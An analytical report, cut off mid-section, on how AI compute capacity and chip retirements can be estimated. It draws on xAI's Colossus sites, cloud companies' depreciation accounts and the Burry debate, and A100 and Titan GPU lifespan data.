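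Anyone counting permits at Colossus would have missed much of its power supply. According to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), xAI used a loophole in clean-air law to run up to 35 gas turbines for a year without a permit, and regulators approved 15 turbines in 2025. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges that xAI is also illegally running 57 turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2.

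The power supply sets an upper limit on what a site can run. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts Colossus 1 at about 198 MW of its own generation plus 300 MW from the grid, or 498 MW in total. Epoch's estimate of 340 MW of IT power, multiplied by its usual PUE of 1.4, comes to 476 MW, which is close to Cleanview's total. Cleanview puts Colossus 2's generation at about 1,300 MW, enough for about 930 MW of IT power at the same PUE. But generators can arrive before the chips they are meant for. If the 1,300 MW figure dates from mid-May 2026, as Cleanview's satellite images do, the site could have powered nearly twice the 490 MW of IT equipment that Epoch counted at the time.

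A supplier's accounts can help outsiders estimate capacity when the owner's are not public. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025) used disclosures by Solaris, which supplies gas turbines to xAI. Solaris expected to have over 1.1 GW of turbines operating for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. Like a permit, this figure measures planned power, not the number of chips that will use it.

Company statements are often the only source for chip models, but their numbers and dates can be unreliable. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives the size of the same cluster as both 200,000 and 180,000 H100s, whereas Musk's breakdown is 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but a satellite image published by Epoch's researchers showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.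 Four months after Musk's announcement, SpaceX's S-1 put Colossus 1 and 2 together at approximately 1.0 GW, which supports the researchers.

None of these sources shows every site. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Adding up observed sites therefore cannot replace the count based on chip sales.

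### The history of the two sites

The table combines data from the Colossus 2 profile and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and its last row comes from Epoch AI's database overview. The final column omits a temporary fall at Colossus 1 in autumn 2025, discussed below.

| Date | Site | Chips added | IT power of that site | Capacity of that site | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100s | 139 MW | 100,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
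| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 50,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s | 278 MW | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 30,000 GB200s | 340 MW | 276,000 | 276,000 |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200s | 239 MW | 278,000 | 554,000 |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB300s | 490 MW | 556,000 | 832,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 220,000 GB300s | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,388,000 |
| End of November 2026 | Colossus 2 | not listed | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,751,000 |

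The chip counts for Colossus 2 come from the S-1, and Epoch's researchers used images to judge when each group of chips could have started running. For the June 2026 row, they calculated that the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. Both figures are slightly below the 946 MW implied by the chip count, but close enough to suggest that SpaceX had completed the expansion.

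The figure of about 550,000 H100e for the end of 2025 depends heavily on when Colossus 2 came online. The trade press reported January 2026, in which case only Colossus 1 was operating at the end of 2025 and the total was 276,000. Epoch AI's date of October is plausible because the chillers were already in place and the turbines looked connected. Epoch AI also gives a one-in-three chance that part of the second group of chips was running by New Year, which raises the upper end of its interval to 714,000. It estimates that xAI used another 61,000 H100e at smaller sites and through cloud companies.

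The opening stock for 2025 is uncertain too, because the second 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 came into service between September 2024 and February 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 40–95% of them were running at the end of 2024, so it puts the opening stock at 139,000 to 195,000 H100e. The stock at the end of 2025 was 554,000 H100e, so net additions at the two sites were 359,000 to 415,000. An analyst who used only the dated steps in the table would start with a stock of 100,000 and calculate net additions of 454,000.

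### Why capacity appears in steps

Chips arrive over weeks or months, but the table adds a whole group on the day the researchers judge that it could run. The second group at Colossus 2 enters on 6 April 2026, the date of a satellite image. The previous image in the timeline is from 13 January, so the chips could have started running at any time between those dates. The dated series puts the two sites' combined capacity at 579 MW on 31 March and 830 MW on 6 April. SpaceX reported 1.0 GW for 31 March.

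SpaceX reports "nameplate compute draw", which Heffernan describes as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw. This figure may include chips that aren't running yet, which could be why it tends to be higher than Epoch's. At the end of June 2026, SpaceX reported 1.4 GW, compared with Epoch's 1.29 GW.

Site estimates also lag behind what xAI owns. Epoch AI notes that its figures for xAI's chips are usually too low because it counts capacity when it comes online. The one exception was a group of GPUs delivered to Colossus 2 in autumn 2025, which Epoch AI counted shortly before they started running.

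The lag was clearer in late 2026. Heffernan reports that on 25 September Musk said Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, or about 1.39 million H100e. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed the site at 946 MW, or 1.11 million H100e. Epoch raised its estimate to 1.475 million by the end of that month. If Musk's count was correct, the outside estimate lagged by at least six weeks.

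Epoch's November figures for the two sites add up to about 1.59 GW, which may already be out of date again. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres as Anthropic's AI* (2026) says that SpaceX reported 1.7 GW for 30 September and expected nearly 2.2 GW by the end of October, but as of 24 November had not confirmed reaching that target. ServerNews reports that two further Colossus 2 sites in Southaven, with about 420,000 GB300s, were due to open in late November and December.

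### Looking for removed chips

The timeline of Colossus 1 contains one apparent retirement. The estimate fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, then returned to 276,000 in November. Contractors had removed some air-cooled chillers while they were adding large cooling towers, which temporarily reduced the visible cooling. Nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone removed chips, but someone who took the series at face value would record a retirement of 67,000 H100e and then an equal gross addition. By February 2026 all the chillers had been disconnected or removed, and the estimate did not change because the new towers were working.

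As with CoreWeave's power figures, replacing chips could leave the estimate unchanged. Suppose SpaceX replaced the 200,000 Hoppers at Colossus 1 with about 133,000 GB200s, which would use the same 278 MW. The site's capacity would rise from 276,000 to about 412,000 H100e. The cooling towers and substations could look the same from above, although a swap this large might require some visible construction. If SpaceX instead sold the Hoppers and left their racks empty, the satellite-based estimate would still be 276,000 H100e. Thermal images from a drone might show that part of the building was cold, but not whether its chips were idle or gone.

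The owner's statements give no sign of a large removal either. Musk's September 2026 breakdown of Colossus 1 lists the same 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s as the 2025 figures. Small losses would be hard to detect in such round numbers. Anthropic's description of the site as having "over 220,000" GPUs is consistent with either the full 230,000 or the failure of several thousand.

The database does record decreases elsewhere, but Epoch AI classes every decrease in its entries from 19 October to 6 November 2026 as a "revision" rather than "buildout progress". Revisions can also inflate additions. Stargate Abilene rose from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100e in the database within five days, but Epoch AI listed only half of the increase as new construction progress. The other half was a correction to the current estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an earlier correction in the opposite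 direction, when a post by Oracle suggested that less of Abilene was running than the researchers had thought. Subtracting one version of the database from another would therefore give the wrong net additions. It is safer to use the latest version for both dates.

### Anthropic's use of Colossus

Anthropic and SpaceX announced on 6 May 2026 that Anthropic would rent Colossus 1 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand*, 2026). Anthropic said this would give it more than 300 MW of "new capacity" within the month, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June. A satellite image taken two weeks later shows no major changes since February apart from some solar panels. Without the announcement, an outside observer would not have known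 that the user had changed.

Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2, which it was due to start using in June. Neither company has said how much, but a rough estimate is possible from the price. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for both sites. That would rent about 380,000 H100e, or about 105,000 more than Colossus 1 holds, at the roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Heffernan attributes the whole payment to Colossus 1, which would mean a price of about $6.20 per H100e-hour.

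The table shows the accounts for May and June 2026. It includes only Colossus 1 and 2, and leaves out Anthropic's uncertain share of Colossus 2.

| Account | Start of May | Gross additions | Transfers | End of June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, as owner | 832,000 H100e | +556,000 | none | 1,388,000 H100e |
| SpaceXAI, as user | 832,000 | +556,000 | −276,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Anthropic, as user | 0 | none | +276,000 | 276,000 |
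| World total, these sites | 832,000 | +556,000 | none | 1,388,000 |

The two users' closing stocks add up to the owner's, which is a useful check. Adding the capacity Anthropic announced to SpaceX's installed capacity would overstate the total by 20%. If Anthropic was also using 105,000 H100e at Colossus 2 by the end of June, its stock would be 381,000 and SpaceXAI's would be about 1,007,000. The other two rows would stay the same.

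The arrangement has since grown. The Russian-language article *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies signed and amended several contracts between May and October. IBTimes UK puts Anthropic's payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX completes delivery, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. At Google's price, that amount would pay for about 940,000 H100e, including roughly 670,000 outside Colossus 1.

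Other customers reduce SpaceXAI's share further. Google's contract, which began in October, covers 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e if they are Blackwells. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open models, pays $150 million a month, enough for about 46,000 H100e at the same price. If all three contracts ran in full on the 1.75 million H100e that Epoch counted in November, SpaceXAI would have under 500,000 left, less than half its June capacity. The new buildings may prevent this, but SpaceXAI's own capacity could still shrink while SpaceX's total grows.

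Some transfers of compute don't appear in rental income. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (measuredai, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor trained a model at Colossus 2 under an agreement that exchanged compute for data and intellectual property. SpaceX then bought Cursor, and Epoch AI expects to count Cursor's compute with SpaceXAI's from now on. The capacity Cursor used would therefore leave SpaceXAI's account and later return to it, even though no chips moved.

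## Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet: depreciation schedules in company accounts

Satellite images and power figures reveal little about chips leaving service. Company accounts may be an alternative, because companies must take equipment off their books when they scrap or sell it. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet own much of the world's AI capacity, and all four publish audited accounts. But these accounts are in dollars and combine AI chips with ordinary servers. Their depreciation schedules also show how companies spread costs over time, not how long chips run.

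### How accounts record a server

When a company buys a server, it adds the purchase cost to its property and equipment. It then charges that cost as an expense over the server's useful life, which is an estimate of how long the company will use it. The yearly expense is called depreciation. Under the usual straight-line method, it is the same every year:

yearly depreciation = purchase cost ÷ useful life

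If a company buys $12 billion of servers, depreciation is $2 billion a year over six years or $4 billion a year over three. The shorter schedule lowers annual profit before tax by an extra $2 billion for the first three years, but the servers, their capacity and the total expense are the same under both schedules.

The accounts report gross cost, accumulated depreciation and book value. Gross cost is what the company originally paid for the equipment it still has. Accumulated depreciation is the part of that cost it has already charged as an expense. Book value is gross cost minus accumulated depreciation.

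An impairment is an extra reduction in an asset's book value when a company no longer expects to recover that value. The company may keep the asset, which often has nothing to do with computers. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* list about $1.3 billion of impairments in 2025, and the fourth-quarter portion was mainly for physical stores. A disposal removes both the gross cost and the accumulated depreciation of equipment that the company scraps or sells.

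The table applies these rules to the $12 billion of servers on a six-year schedule, assuming they have no scrap value.

| Event | Gross cost | Accumulated depreciation | Loss on disposal | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company scraps the servers after four years | −$12 billion | −$8 billion | $4 billion | lost |
| Company scraps them after six years | −$12 billion | −$12 billion | none | lost |
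| Company keeps running them in year seven | no change | no change | none | no change |

A server that reaches the end of its useful life has a book value of zero, but its owner can keep running it for years without recording more depreciation. Book value is therefore a poor guide to installed capacity. Gross cost is better because it includes these servers. Amazon's gross cost explicitly includes fully depreciated assets, according to edgar.tools (2026), a website that extracts data from company filings.

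### Changes in useful lives since 2020

SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) describes how the large cloud companies moved from useful lives of three or four years to six. Amazon made the first change in January 2020. The table also draws on Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*, which quote the companies' filings.

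| Company | Effective date | Change in useful life | Effect on first year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2020 | servers, 3 to 4 years | – |
| Amazon | January 2022 | servers, 4 to 5 years; networking, 5 to 6 | −$3.6 billion |
| Amazon | January 2024 | servers, 5 to 6 years | −$3.2 billion |
| Amazon | January 2025 | some servers and networking, 6 to 5 years | +$1.4 billion |
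| Meta | January 2025 | most servers and network assets, from 4–5 to 5.5 years | −$2.9 billion |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | servers and networking, 4 to 6 years | – |
| Alphabet | by 2023 | servers, from 3 or 4 to 6 years | – |

According to their annual reports published in 2026, Amazon depreciates most servers over five to six years and Meta over 5.5 years. Microsoft gives a range of two to six years in its report for the year to June 2026, and Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* give "generally" six years. For smaller cloud companies, SiliconANGLE lists six years at CoreWeave, five at Lambda Labs and four at Nebius.

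Microsoft attributed the longer useful lives to software that made its equipment more efficient to operate, and Amazon attributed them to better hardware, software and data-centre designs. The longer lives also raised profits. The companies made most of these accounting changes before they bought large numbers of AI chips.

In January 2025 Amazon shortened the useful lives of some of its equipment, and Meta lengthened its own. Meta (2025) expected its change to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion, and Hudson Labs reports that the actual reduction was $2.92 billion. Both companies buy large numbers of AI chips, so an analyst who treated useful life as service life would conclude that similar hardware had begun to last longer at Meta and for less time at Amazon.

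### Amazon's shorter lives and early retirements

Amazon attributed the shorter useful lives to faster technology development, particularly in AI and machine learning. It did not say which servers the change covered, though the quarterly figures give some indication. The change added $217 million to depreciation in the first quarter of 2025, $280 million in the second and $392 million in the third. The total for the year was $1.4 billion, which leaves about $510 million for the fourth quarter.

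Servers Amazon already owned would add roughly the same amount each quarter, so most of the rise must come from new purchases. Moving a new server from a six-year to a five-year schedule raises its yearly depreciation by 1/30 of its cost (1/5 − 1/6), or 1/120 per quarter. The quarterly effect grew by about $290 million between the first and fourth quarters, which implies that Amazon added about $35 billion of equipment to the five-year group in roughly nine months. The gross cost of all its servers and networking equipment grew by $59 billion over the full year. Most of the new equipment therefore seems to have gone into the five-year group, as expected if that group is mostly AI servers.

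Amazon also retired some equipment early, separately from the change in useful lives. According to the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry, the early retirements led to $920 million of accelerated depreciation in the fourth quarter of 2024, and Amazon expected them to reduce operating income by a further $0.6 billion in 2025.

These two amounts allow a rough estimate of how much equipment Amazon retired, assuming that their sum, about $1.5 billion, was the equipment's remaining book value. The equipment would have originally cost about $3 billion if it was halfway through a six-year life, or about $4.6 billion if it had two years left. Amazon's servers and networking equipment had a gross cost of $113 billion at the end of 2024, so the early retirements came to roughly 3–4% of that. The share of Amazon's AI capacity retired could be much smaller, because the equipment was presumably a few years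 old and may have included few AI chips.

### Burry's claim and the replies

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by using unrealistically long useful lives. *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025) reports that he called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry considers a useful life of two to three years realistic, according to AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025).

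Burry's estimate averages about $59 billion a year. In the $12 billion example, a company that uses six years when three would be correct understates depreciation by $2 billion a year, or one-sixth of the servers' cost. At that rate, an understatement of $59 billion would require about $350 billion of servers less than three years old. The four companies' latest annual reports put the gross cost of their servers and related equipment at about $610 billion, though this includes older machines and networking. Burry's total is therefore plausible if three years is the right life. The understatement on any one purchase is temporary, because in years four to six of the example the company still records $2 billion a year of depreciation, when on a three-year schedule it would record none. But a company that increases its server purchases every year will keep understating its total depreciation.

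Nvidia defended the industry's estimates of four to six years in a November statement, citing real-world evidence and usage trends, according to AFP. An Nvidia spokesperson also pointed to the second-hand market, where buyers use older chips for inference and scientific computing. Nvidia has an interest in longer estimates, because customers would find its chips harder to justify if they had to write them off in three years. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the opposite impression in March 2025 while promoting the new Blackwell chips, when he said there were "not many" circumstances in which the older Hopper chips were fine.

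Ma reports that the research firm Alpine Macro gave three reasons for expecting chips to last longer. Software updates can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Demand for inference is growing, and old chips can often do the same work as new ones if more of them are used. Chinese buyers also want more chips than they can get, and chips sold to them would count as transferred rather than retired.

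SiliconANGLE expects companies to keep chips in service by giving them less demanding work. It describes two years of training, two years of serving users in real time and two years of less urgent work such as batch processing. Repurposing chips this way leaves the installed stock unchanged. Although the three stages total six years, SiliconANGLE expects large cloud companies to settle on a useful life of five years. It discloses that many of the companies it discusses are sponsors or clients of its affiliates.

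### How long chips run and how much they earn

The two sides often answer different questions. One is how long a chip can physically run, which depends on failures and repairs. The evidence for this includes measured failure rates and examples of old chips still in use. The other is how much a chip can earn late in its life, which depends on rental prices and on what newer chips can do. A chip may run for eight years but earn back so little of its price after year three that a six-year schedule is too long.

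Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, argues for shorter chip lives on economic grounds in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He argues that there are too few second-hand buyers to absorb the chips Nvidia now sells, and that each new generation lowers the resale value of the last. He cites a fall in H100 rental prices from over $8 an hour to $2.10 in December 2025, while A100s rented for $1.35. In his view, these prices cover little more than operating costs. Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, told AFP that chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years. On a six-year schedule, chips of that age would still have a third to a half of their original book value.

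Even if these figures are right, owners may still have reason to keep the chips running. An H100 needs about 2 kW at peak, including cooling, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 20 cents an hour. Staff, buildings and maintenance add to that, but the purchase price is already spent and doesn't affect the decision. Rental income of $2.10 an hour could therefore justify running the chip even if it is too low to repay the original investment.

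Kshirsagar's better argument is that when a data centre can't get more power, its owner should replace an old chip that still covers its running costs if a newer one would earn enough more from the same electricity.

The CoreWeave case suggests that the difference was small in 2025, because at Epoch AI's assumed prices a megawatt of H100s earned about as much as a megawatt of Blackwells. Replacing the H100s would have cost a great deal and brought in almost no extra revenue. Kshirsagar expected H100s to become uneconomic as Blackwells spread, but CoreWeave reported in 2026 that rents for older chips had risen. H100s could still become uneconomic if there is a surplus of chips later.

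### What spending and gross cost show

Companies and journalists most often quote capital spending, or capex, but it includes land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Gross cost by type of equipment is more useful, and the next table gives it for each company's servers. The Meta row uses edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026). The Alphabet row is 60% of the company's technical infrastructure, because edgar.tools estimates that servers and network equipment make up about that share.

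| Company | What the figure covers | Start of year | End of year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | servers and networking | $113 billion | $172 billion | 52% |
| Meta, 2025 | servers and network assets | $68 billion | $98 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | servers, networking and software | $133 billion | $216 billion | 63% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | servers and networking | about $85 billion | about $122 billion | 44% |

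These increases are net of disposals, so they resemble net additions measured at the original purchase price. They greatly understate growth in AI capacity because the accounts include a large stock of ordinary servers and networks, and because a dollar spent on AI chips buys more computing power each year. Alphabet's figure rose by 44% in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that Google's operating AI capacity grew about 3.6-fold.

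Companies can also pay for equipment long before or after it is delivered. Microsoft paid $115.9 billion for property and equipment in the year to June 2026, while the amount it owed for purchases rose from $6.9 billion to $26.7 billion. It also spent cash to help its suppliers buy server components, and records this spending under other investing activities, outside capex. A count based on cash capex would miss the unpaid equipment, and counting the component purchases would add capacity that doesn't exist yet.

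Company accounts can also include equipment that isn't ready for use. Alphabet lists these assets separately and starts depreciating them when they are ready. They include unfinished data centres and servers that Alphabet is still assembling. Their total rose from $50.6 billion to $78.6 billion in 2025, and this $28 billion rise was about 30% of the year's increase in the gross cost of all Alphabet's property and equipment. Excluding these assets makes the accounts a closer measure of installed capacity.

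A company's own power figures are a useful comparison. In late 2025 Amazon said it had added 3.8 GW of power capacity in 12 months. That figure doesn't depend on useful lives or prices, but some of the power may not have had servers connected to it yet.

### Estimating removals from accumulated depreciation

Accumulated depreciation rises with each year's expense and falls when equipment leaves the books. If a company publishes the balance at both ends of the year and the expense in between, an analyst can estimate what left:

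implied removals = opening accumulated depreciation + year's depreciation − closing accumulated depreciation

The table applies this to Microsoft and Alphabet. Alphabet's yearly expense comes from PortfolioSavvy's *Depreciation of Alphabet Inc. from 31 Dec 2021 to 31 Dec 2025*. The last row uses unrounded balances.

| | Microsoft, year to June 2025 | Microsoft, year to June 2026 | Alphabet, 2025 |
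|---|---|---|---|
| Opening accumulated depreciation | $76.4 billion | $93.7 billion | $79.4 billion |
| Year's depreciation | $22.0 billion | $34.3 billion | $21.1 billion |
| Closing accumulated depreciation | $93.7 billion | $118.7 billion | $98.5 billion |
| Implied removals | $4.8 billion | $9.3 billion | $2.0 billion |

The last row equals the equipment's original cost if all of it was fully depreciated when it left, and understates that cost if some of it left earlier. The calculation covers all property, including buildings and office furniture, and exchange rates or accounting adjustments could affect it. It can't show whether the company scrapped the equipment or sold it to someone who still uses it.

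Even so, it gives a rough idea of how many AI servers Microsoft could have removed. The gross cost of Microsoft's servers rose by $83.0 billion after removals. If all $9.3 billion was for servers, and they were fully depreciated, Microsoft added servers costing about $92.3 billion and removed servers costing 10% of that.

The share by computing power would be much smaller. If performance per dollar rose by 49% a year throughout, the rate Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, a dollar spent five years ago bought about one-seventh as much performance as a dollar spent today. If the servers removed were five years old, they would equal about 1.4% of the capacity added, even if all of them were AI servers. This is close to the 1% that the sales-based formula gives for a five-year life and 2.5-fold growth. If the servers were three years old, they would equal about 3% of the capacity added.

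Some published figures make disposals harder to find. Amazon (2026) reports its purchases of property and equipment after subtracting "proceeds from sales and incentives", so selling old servers makes its spending on new ones look lower. Used servers may also sell for very little, so even a large disposal might barely change the figure.

### Leases and joint ventures

A company can add capacity by leasing it, and the accounting depends on the type of lease. Under a finance lease, the company generally uses the asset for nearly all of its estimated life or pays for nearly all of its value. It records the asset with the property it owns. Other long leases are operating leases, and the company records those assets separately. In 2025, Amazon acquired $2.9 billion of assets under finance leases and $19.9 billion under operating leases, which can include warehouses and shops.

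This classification affected Microsoft's expected capex for 2026. In July the company extended the useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's life on the old schedule but only 60% on the new one, so more of Microsoft's future data-centre leases will count as operating leases. Microsoft includes finance leases in capex but excludes operating leases. CFO Dive (2026) reports that the change lowered expected capex from $190 billion to about $175 billion, with no change in investment plans. Estimating new capacity from capex would therefore have wrongly shown a cut of about 8%.

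Companies also define capex differently. Meta includes the principal it repays on finance leases, so the cost of a leased asset enters its capex over several years, though the capacity may be available from the start. Microsoft counts these leases differently, so the two companies' capex figures are not directly comparable.

Gross property and recorded operating-lease assets both exclude leases that haven't started. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of these leases at the end of June 2026, mostly for data centres, starting between its 2027 and 2033 financial years (techstock01 (2026), in *Microsoft*). This is more than ten times the $24.2 billion of operating-lease assets on its balance sheet. None of it is installed capacity yet, and a lease for a building may not include any chips.

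A company's accounts can leave out running equipment that belongs to a joint venture. If the company controls the venture under the accounting rules, it includes all of the venture's assets in its accounts, even if it owns only part of the venture. Otherwise, it records its stake as an investment, and the venture's servers don't appear in its property and equipment. Microsoft, for example, owned about 25% of OpenAI in June 2026 but did not include OpenAI's assets with its own.

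Suppose a technology company and an investment fund build a $12 billion data centre through a venture that the company doesn't control. Even if the company ran every chip in it, its accounts would contain an investment and perhaps a lease, not a $12 billion increase in gross server cost. If the company later bought out the fund, the servers would enter its accounts all at once, and an analyst could mistake the purchase for new capacity.

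## Nvidia's A100: how a chip generation leaves service

Company accounts record equipment leaving the books but don't separate AI chips from ordinary servers, so following a single chip generation shows more clearly how and when AI chips leave service. According to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Nvidia produced the A100 from 2020 to 2024. The earliest A100s are now about six years old, which is the useful life that several large owners assign to servers in their accounts.

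### From the largest models to other work

The table gives Epoch AI's older estimate of the capacity of Ampere, the Nvidia generation that includes the A100, converted to H100e.

| End of year | Ampere capacity | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34,000 H100e | 24% |
| 2021 | 220,000 | 66% |
| 2022 | 750,000 | 87% |
| 2023 | 890,000 | 62% |
| 2024 | 830,000 | 21% |

Between 2022 and 2024, Ampere's capacity grew slightly, but its share fell by three-quarters because buyers were adding Hopper chips so quickly. The small drop in capacity during 2024 comes from the model, as nobody counted chips being removed. The capacity levels are also uncertain, since Epoch AI's later sales data put additions in 2022 at about 283,000 H100e, roughly half the increase in this table.

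Epoch AI also measures how long a chip design is used for the largest training runs, counting from the chip's release to the publication of the last "frontier" model trained on it. A model is "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. For five designs released since Nvidia's V100, the A100's predecessor, the median is 3.9 years and the range is 2.3 to 4.5. Epoch AI assumes that the last frontier model trained on the A100 has already been published, because none had appeared for at least seven months, longer than 95% of the past gaps between frontier models on the same chip. The A100's last frontier model therefore appeared between late 2022 and late 2024.

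These lifespans are slightly too long, because developers publish models weeks or months after training them. Epoch AI also doesn't know which chips trained nine of the frontier models that could affect the result. More importantly for tracking capacity, the lifespans end when developers repurpose the chips, not when they retire them.

Much of the A100's later work is smaller training runs, serving users and scientific computing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a University of Illinois system with 448 A100s that runs scientific and machine-learning jobs. Its A100s were busy about 51% of the time, and its H100s, which the university was still bringing into service, about 20%.

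Rental prices suggest that customers value A100s more than their speed alone would justify. In December 2025, an A100 rented for $1.35 an hour, according to prices cited by Princeton CITP. That was 64% of the H100's price for 32% of its peak speed, so the A100 cost twice as much as the H100 per H100e-hour. CoreWeave raised prices for both generations by 30–50% in late 2026.

### Two claims about old chips in service

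In February 2026 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), reportedly said that AWS had never retired an A100 server. The source is Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), an automatically written news report about his interview at a Cisco conference. Cisco's *Cloud & AI at Scale* confirms that the session took place but provides no transcript. Oreskovic's *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman pushes back against Elon Musk’s space data centers plan* (2026) reports another remark that appears in Fintool's account, which makes the rest of that account more credible.

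Garman's full answer is narrower than the headline version because he made an exception for servers that "fail or something like that". He said AWS had kept the others because customers still wanted them. He was therefore claiming that AWS has not removed working A100s by choice, and he did not say how many have failed. He said newer chips give up some numerical precision to run AI faster, so some customers who run scientific calculations can't move to Blackwells.

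The claim is compatible with Amazon's early retirement of some equipment in late 2024, as long as that equipment didn't include working A100 servers. Goedecke suggests that AWS may have a backlog of unused A100s and swap them in when others fail, which could keep the number in service constant while chips were being lost. Garman also has a commercial interest in making old servers look valuable. Even so, a company with a large A100 fleet would have found it hard to make this claim if most of the chips had worn out after three years.

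Goedecke also reports that Google has publicly claimed to have eight-year-old TPUs in production at "100% utilization". This report is second-hand and doesn't include the number of chips. If accurate, it shows that some AI chips can run for eight years, but not what fraction of the original chips is still in service, because the utilisation figure covers only those that remain.

### Titan's failures and replacements

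The most complete public record of GPUs leaving service comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed failures among Titan's 18,688 Nvidia GPUs over a six-year productive period. The data cover more than 100,000 GPU-years, where one GPU-year is one GPU running for a year.

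Epoch AI takes a mean of 2.9 years between failures per GPU from this study, which is hard to reconcile with the underlying data. At that rate, the 100,000 GPU-years in the data would contain about 34,000 failures. Min, Hong and colleagues counted 4,220 failures in the same data among the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016 (*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, 2023). Only a few of the newer GPUs failed, so the overall rate was roughly one failure per 24 GPU-years.

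The two figures don't cover exactly the same events. Min and colleagues include two kinds of failure, serious memory errors and lost connections to the host computer. *SSH-Net* (2026), another analysis of the Titan data, notes that a GPU position could fail several times, while the count of 4,220 includes only each GPU's first failure. Counting repeat failures could narrow the gap, but they would have to be very common to close an eightfold difference.

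Epoch AI used the 2.9-year figure to set its assumed five-year lifespan, which is the geometric mean of about three and nine years. With 24 years instead of three, the same calculation would give about 15 years. That wouldn't be a good estimate of service life either, because owners remove many GPUs that have not failed.

Titan's GPU-related job failures rose sharply in 2015, and the laboratory decided to replace about half of the GPUs, according to *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on Titan*. More than 30,000 GPUs served in the machine's 18,688 positions over its life, so the laboratory removed at least 11,300 while Titan was still operating, well over twice the number of recorded failures. Thousands of the removed GPUs must have had neither of the two recorded kinds of failure, though some may have had other faults.

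Diamond and Gilbert (2026), in *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure*, modelled these replacements as the operator's choice, in each period, to keep a GPU running or replace it, given its age, its own failures and events nearby. Across 14,344 GPU positions, a GPU was more likely to be replaced if neighbouring GPUs had failed or had recently been replaced. A technician who has already opened a cabinet can replace other parts at little extra cost. A model that treats each GPU's removal as independent will therefore get the timing wrong, even if its average failure rate is correct.

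Much of Titan's trouble also came from failing resistors on the GPUs' circuit boards. Min and colleagues report that both kinds of failure were typical signs of this defect. Cooling mattered too, since cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet and GPUs near the top failed more often. Goedecke finds from the study's survival curves that over 95% of GPUs in the bottom third of the cabinets survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from over 60% to over 90% depending on position.

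Some of the GPUs in these curves were removed before they failed. The usual method counts such a GPU as a survivor until its removal and ignores it afterwards. This works if the removed GPUs were no more likely to fail than those that stayed in service. If the laboratory first removed the GPUs most likely to fail, the curves overstate how many would have survived.

Titan's remaining GPUs all left service when the laboratory shut the machine down in 2019. Only about one in seven of the GPUs that served in Titan had a recorded failure, so an analyst with perfect failure data would have missed most of the retirements.

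### Interruptions are not retirements

The other study behind Epoch AI's assumed lifespan covers a training run for Llama 3.1, one of Meta's language models. Meta published the interruptions from 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, a total of about 2,424 GPU-years. Epoch AI counts 268 interruptions related to GPUs, or one per nine GPU-years.

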